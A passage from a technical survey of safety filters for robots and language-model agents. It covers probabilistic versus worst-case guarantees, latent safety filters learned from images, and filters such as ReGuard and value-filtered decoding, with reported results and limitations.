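Probabilistic methods have the opposite weakness, because their guarantees can hold even if the system always fails in some rare situation. A car that crashes whenever it meets a certain kind of roadworks, which happens on one trip in 10,000, is still safe on 99.99% of trips. Engineers could repair this systematic fault if they knew about it, so Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees poorly suited to self-driving cars.

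Random testing is a poor way to find such faults. In the simulated games of Nguyen and colleagues, the robot with the gameplay filter stayed safe 84% of the time under random pushes, but only 3% of the time against the opponent trained to defeat it. Random pushes seldom combine in the most damaging way. If one random push in ten were harmful and a fall required ten harmful pushes in a row, only one ten-push sequence in ten billion would cause a fall. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that showing an acceptable level of safety for automated driving could take hundreds of millions of miles of testing on real roads.

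Industrial standards allow some risk. Hess and colleagues describe how engineers calculate the rate of severe harm by multiplying four quantities: the rate of hazardous behaviour, the probability that it leads to a critical event, the probability that the event cannot be controlled, and the probability of severe harm if it isn't. Suppose hazardous behaviour occurs once per 1,000 hours and the three probabilities are 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. Severe harm then occurs about once in 200,000 hours. If a filter reduced the probability that the event cannot be controlled from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, severe harm would occur about once in 20 million hours. But to claim that figure, engineers would have to estimate how often each of the errors described above makes the filter fail.

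The two approaches can be combined. If a filter is safe for every disturbance in W, and all its other assumptions hold, the car can crash only when a disturbance falls outside W, so the probability of a crash is at most the probability of such a disturbance. For example, if the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s² on one approach in 10,000, a filter designed for 4 m/s² fails on at most one approach in 10,000. The probability of weak braking is easier to estimate than the crash rate, because engineers can measure deceleration every time the car brakes hard, but may drive for years without seeing a crash. The estimate still depends on rare measurements of very weak braking, and it holds only while the roads and brakes remain like those in the data.

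## Do these methods work when the agent sees only images or text?

They partly work. Filters that judge safety from camera images have reduced how often robot arms spill or topple things, and a similar filter has prevented many crashes by language-model agents in simulation. But the guarantees are much weaker than when the state is known, because these filters depend on learned representations that may leave out information that matters for safety.

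Suppose the braking car has only a camera. One photograph can show that the wall is 20 metres away, but not whether the car is moving at 10 m/s and can still stop, or at 16 m/s and cannot. A second photograph taken a tenth of a second later reveals the speed, because the wall is 1 metre closer at 10 m/s and 1.6 metres closer at 16 m/s. A filter that works from images therefore has to use past observations as well as the present one.

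An agent's information state z is everything it has observed and done so far, or a summary of it. Several physical states may be consistent with the same z. To avoid failure with certainty, the agent has to avoid it in all of them, so the viability kernel becomes a set of information states:

Ω\* is the set of information states z from which some policy, acting on information states alone, keeps every physical state consistent with the current information state outside F at all times.

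An information state can be unsafe even if every physical state consistent with it is viable. Suppose fog hides whether a fallen tree blocks the left lane or the right, and the car is too close to stop. The car can escape by steering right in the first case and left in the second, so both physical states lie in the ordinary kernel. But the agent has to choose the same action in both, and either choice causes a crash in one of them. If the fog will lift before the car has to turn, the information state may still be safe, so the computation must also account for what the agent will learn later.

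A safety filter must be more cautious when the agent cannot observe the full physical state. If the camera cannot distinguish a wet road from a dry one, the filter has to apply the wet road's lower speed limit on both. Some methods relax this requirement. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) checks constraints against a probability distribution over physical states, which limits the chance of a violation but does not rule it out.

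### Learning a filter from recorded images

Nobody can write down the equations of motion for an open bag of sweets, or list the physical states that match a photograph of one. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, avoid both problems with a "latent safety filter". A neural network compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and the filter does all its calculations on that list. They build it in four steps:

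1. They record a robot's images, joint positions and actions, and train a world model on them. Its encoder turns observations into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state z′ after an action.
2. They label the images in which a failure is visible, such as sweets on the table. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to be negative for these and positive for the rest, so it can replace the margin function g.
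3. They learn a safety value function and a fallback policy entirely from the world model's predictions, using the discounted safety recursion.
4. On the robot, a switching filter checks the value of the latent state that the world model predicts after each proposed action.

The person who labels the images only has to recognise failures that have happened, because the recursion finds the earlier states that lead to them. In one simulated recording, a robot arm pushed two blocks too hard. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when both blocks had fallen, but the value function classified the state as unsafe at step 14, when they began to tip.

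The recordings must contain failures, although the robot does not have to fail again during step 3. The recursion averages over the predicted next states, whereas computing a robust safe set would mean using the worst one. It also assumes that z describes the situation completely, so it does not check every physical state that z might represent.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The value function learned from images classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for one learned from the true state. From 250 states where a collision could be avoided, the image-based fallback avoided it in 240 cases and the fallback based on the true state in 246.

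In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. The task policy had already been trained with a penalty for toppling them. The table compares results from 50 starting positions for the latent filter and for a filter that used the same world model to predict a discounted risk of failure.

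| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The hardest test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motions, 150 of the arm picking up the bag without a spill, and 150 of spills. To produce an unsafe task policy, the researchers trained it on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so that lifting the bag by the wrong end spilled nothing. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

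The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, while the transition model could predict only how a Skittles bag moves. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would protect the robot only from failures that its world model can predict.

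### What the latent state leaves out

A world model can learn to make good predictions while discarding information that matters for safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case. The system has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and is safe as long as x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The encoder keeps only x₁, and x₂ grows on its own without affecting x₁.

Suppose x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ doubles every second. If x₂ starts at 0, the system is safe forever. If it starts at 0.01, the system fails after about 6.6 seconds. In both cases the latent state stays at 0, and the world model predicts it perfectly. No amount of training would let a monitor that receives only latent states and actions distinguish the two cases.

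The same paper also proves that a barrier function on the latent state can protect the real system if the discarded variables settle down by themselves and the function keeps two extra margins. One margin is for the world model's error, and the other is for how much safety can vary among physical states that share a latent state. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows experimentally that a latent filter can choose unsafe actions when the latent state lacks a variable the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of a pan.

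More often, the encoder gives some safe and some unsafe situations nearly the same latent state, so the filter must accept both or refuse both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe transitions are refused if the filter refuses both. They sort recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and actions. The "overlap" is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe transitions are in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15% of the safe transitions to catch every unsafe one in the data.

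They then compared three filters on a simulated navigation task, all calibrated to the same bound on the probability of accepting an unsafe action. The first added a safety classifier to an already trained world model, the second used the safety labels to train the world model itself, and the third trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model's encoder discarded, but only if that information is in the image.

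### Unfamiliar predictions and new constraints

A world model can also be wrong about situations outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which the training recordings never showed a car entering one of two forbidden regions. The world model predicted that a car driving into that region would jump to a safe place outside it. A value function trained on such predictions can classify a fatal action as safe.

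Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement u, much as Dyna-SAuR does. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the largest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive constant. The value function then steers the robot away from visible failures and from situations the world model does not know. The table shows the results for a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, over 1,000 starting positions.

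| Filter | Success | Failure | Did not finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, also counting ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the latent filter, but it overrode five times as many actions. The last row shows that a filter often leaves the task unfinished when its measure of disagreement makes it avoid random but familiar motion, which it does not need to avoid. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded attempts at Jenga in which the tower had collapsed, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

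A statistical method sets ε to limit how often familiar situations trigger false alarms, but it does not limit the share of dangerous predictions that the filter misses.

Other follow-ups change the intervention or the constraint. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the sudden switch to the fallback with a smooth correction. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the failure set while the robot is running by showing it an image of what must not happen. The failure set then contains every latent state similar enough to that image. During training, the method treats randomly chosen recorded images as constraints, so one value function can serve many constraints.

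World models do not organise their latent states by what users care about, so Agrawal and colleagues train an additional network to measure similarity. When a simulated car started in a state from which it could be kept safe, AnySafe kept it safe 92% of the time, about the same as a filter trained for a single constraint (91%). Without the additional network, AnySafe succeeded 84% of the time. A real robot arm also swept sweets across a table while avoiding a region that the user had picked with a photograph, and fewer than 2% of the recorded states violated the constraint. The method works only for images like those in the world model's training data, and the similarity network needs detailed labels, such as the positions of the objects.

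In a November 2026 master's thesis, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained these filters in simulation for a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1, and then fine-tuned them on 157 recordings from the real robot. The filters corrected the robot's walking speed and direction, while a separate controller moved its joints. In each of ten test layouts, a bin stood so close to the robot's path that the robot always hit it without a filter.

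| Sensor | Reached goal, before fine-tuning | Collided, before | Reached goal, after fine-tuning | Collided, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Laser scanner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In simulation, the camera filter reached the goal in 72% of runs. A laser scanner measures distance directly, while the camera filter has to infer it from images, which look different in a real laboratory than in simulation. Li also tested versions that used a world model to predict the next latent state. After fine-tuning, this changed the result of at most one run in ten, too few to draw a conclusion.

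### Replacing refusal with recovery

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, and acts by writing text, such as a command to click a button. Most guardrails for these agents classify each proposed output as harmful or harmless and block the harmful ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking is not always safe. For example, if an agent is steering a car toward an obstacle at high speed, refusing to act causes a crash.

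These methods define failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an empty bank account, and not by the wording of the output. A text agent's information state is its history of text, and the safe set contains the histories from which it can still avoid failure. Suppose a shopping cart holds $90 of goods, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only two more items before checkout. If no item costs more than $15, the total cannot fall below $60, so the agent's history is already outside the safe set even though it has not bought anything yet.

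The text may also leave out something important. If a page shows a total of $48 but not whether delivery costs $0 or $5, a cautious filter must treat the cart as over budget. Pandya and colleagues mention this case in a footnote, but for simplicity they assume that each history corresponds to a single state of the world.

The filter ReGuard is a small language model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned with the discounted safety recursion in a simulator that provides the true margin. It estimates how close an action will bring the agent to failure and proposes another action if that one is unsafe. Like other safety filters, it can protect different agents.

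In the first of three simulated settings, the model read a description of a road and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how well each model drove when it made every decision itself.

| Driver | Reached goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy that knows the true state | 85% | 13% |
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% |
| Model trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44% | 56% |
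| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 68% |

The GPT models were not trained for this task, and newer models might do better. ReGuard's predictions of whether escape was still possible agreed almost perfectly with those of the policy that had access to the true state (an F1 score of 0.99). But ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions after which its recovery failed. A filter's guarantee depends on a fallback that works after every accepted action, so this error undermines the guarantee.

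Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to filter the actions of several Llama models, and ReGuard gave the highest success rate with each. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, which they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. The retrained LlamaGuard had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it rejected an action. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because LlamaGuard flagged the danger too late, like the one-step check on the car in front of the wall.

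In the second setting, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and three smaller Llama models each succeeded from four or five. Eight carts are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that a capable general model may not need a special safety policy for familiar tasks.

In the third setting, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 45% to 64%, or from 26% to 42% for a driver who listened only to urgent warnings. The researchers included the correct steering direction in ReGuard's prompt, so the experiment tested the timing and persuasiveness of its advice, not whether it could work out the safe direction.

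### Filtering an answer word by word

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter as a language model writes an answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The value V of a partial answer is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues as usual. The filter allows a token only if the value after adding it is at least a threshold c.

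The filtered model has a proven "safety floor", meaning that from every partial answer it can reach, the finished answer is safe with probability at least c. This holds because the value of a partial answer is the average of the values after each possible next token, and removing the tokens with the lowest values can only raise that average.

With c = 0.9, the floor still permits one unsafe answer in ten. It also differs from a viability kernel, because V measures what the model would probably write rather than what it could write. A partial answer may have a low value even though the model could still stop and decline the request.

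The proof requires the exact value of V and at least one acceptable token at every step. In practice, a small network estimates V from the language model's internal activity, and the algorithm tests a limited number of candidate tokens. If none passes, it uses the one with the highest estimate. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the lower bound for the deployed filter.

Einbinder and colleagues do calibrate the deployed filter, but against needless interventions. They choose c so that the filter changes at most a chosen share of the answers that would have been safe anyway. With exact values, and a model that answers every prompt safely with probability p, this share is at most

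c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.9, the bound is 11% for c = 0.5 and 100% for c = 0.9, which is no limit. So it is hard to combine a high floor with a useful limit on interventions.

On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. A rival method, which makes safer tokens more likely but excludes none, reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the test cannot detect harms that the model misses.

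### A failure set, a model and a fallback

The control methods assume that engineers can specify the failure set. They can do so for a shopping budget, where the margin is the budget minus the cart total. It is much less clear that they can for harmful text, which Einbinder and colleagues rely on a language model to evaluate, or for a breach of privacy that may go unnoticed for months. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that ReGuard works only for the safety rule it was trained on, although different users may need different rules.

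The assumption of a faithful model is harder to meet. ReGuard learned to drive in a simulator with three state variables, where a language model played the human driver. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators that reliably show whether an outcome was safe, and that these don't yet exist for many of the tasks people give to agents. A robot's world model learns from recordings of the same arm and table the robot will use, but a web agent may encounter a site that has changed since its training or a person who reacts differently from the simulated one.

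Whether a fallback exists depends on the task. An agent that drafts documents can usually stop without causing harm. In the shopping test, however, doing nothing meant overspending at checkout, and the agent could avoid this only while it had enough removals left. No recovery policy can undo some actions, such as sending a confidential email, so a filter has to block them before they happen.
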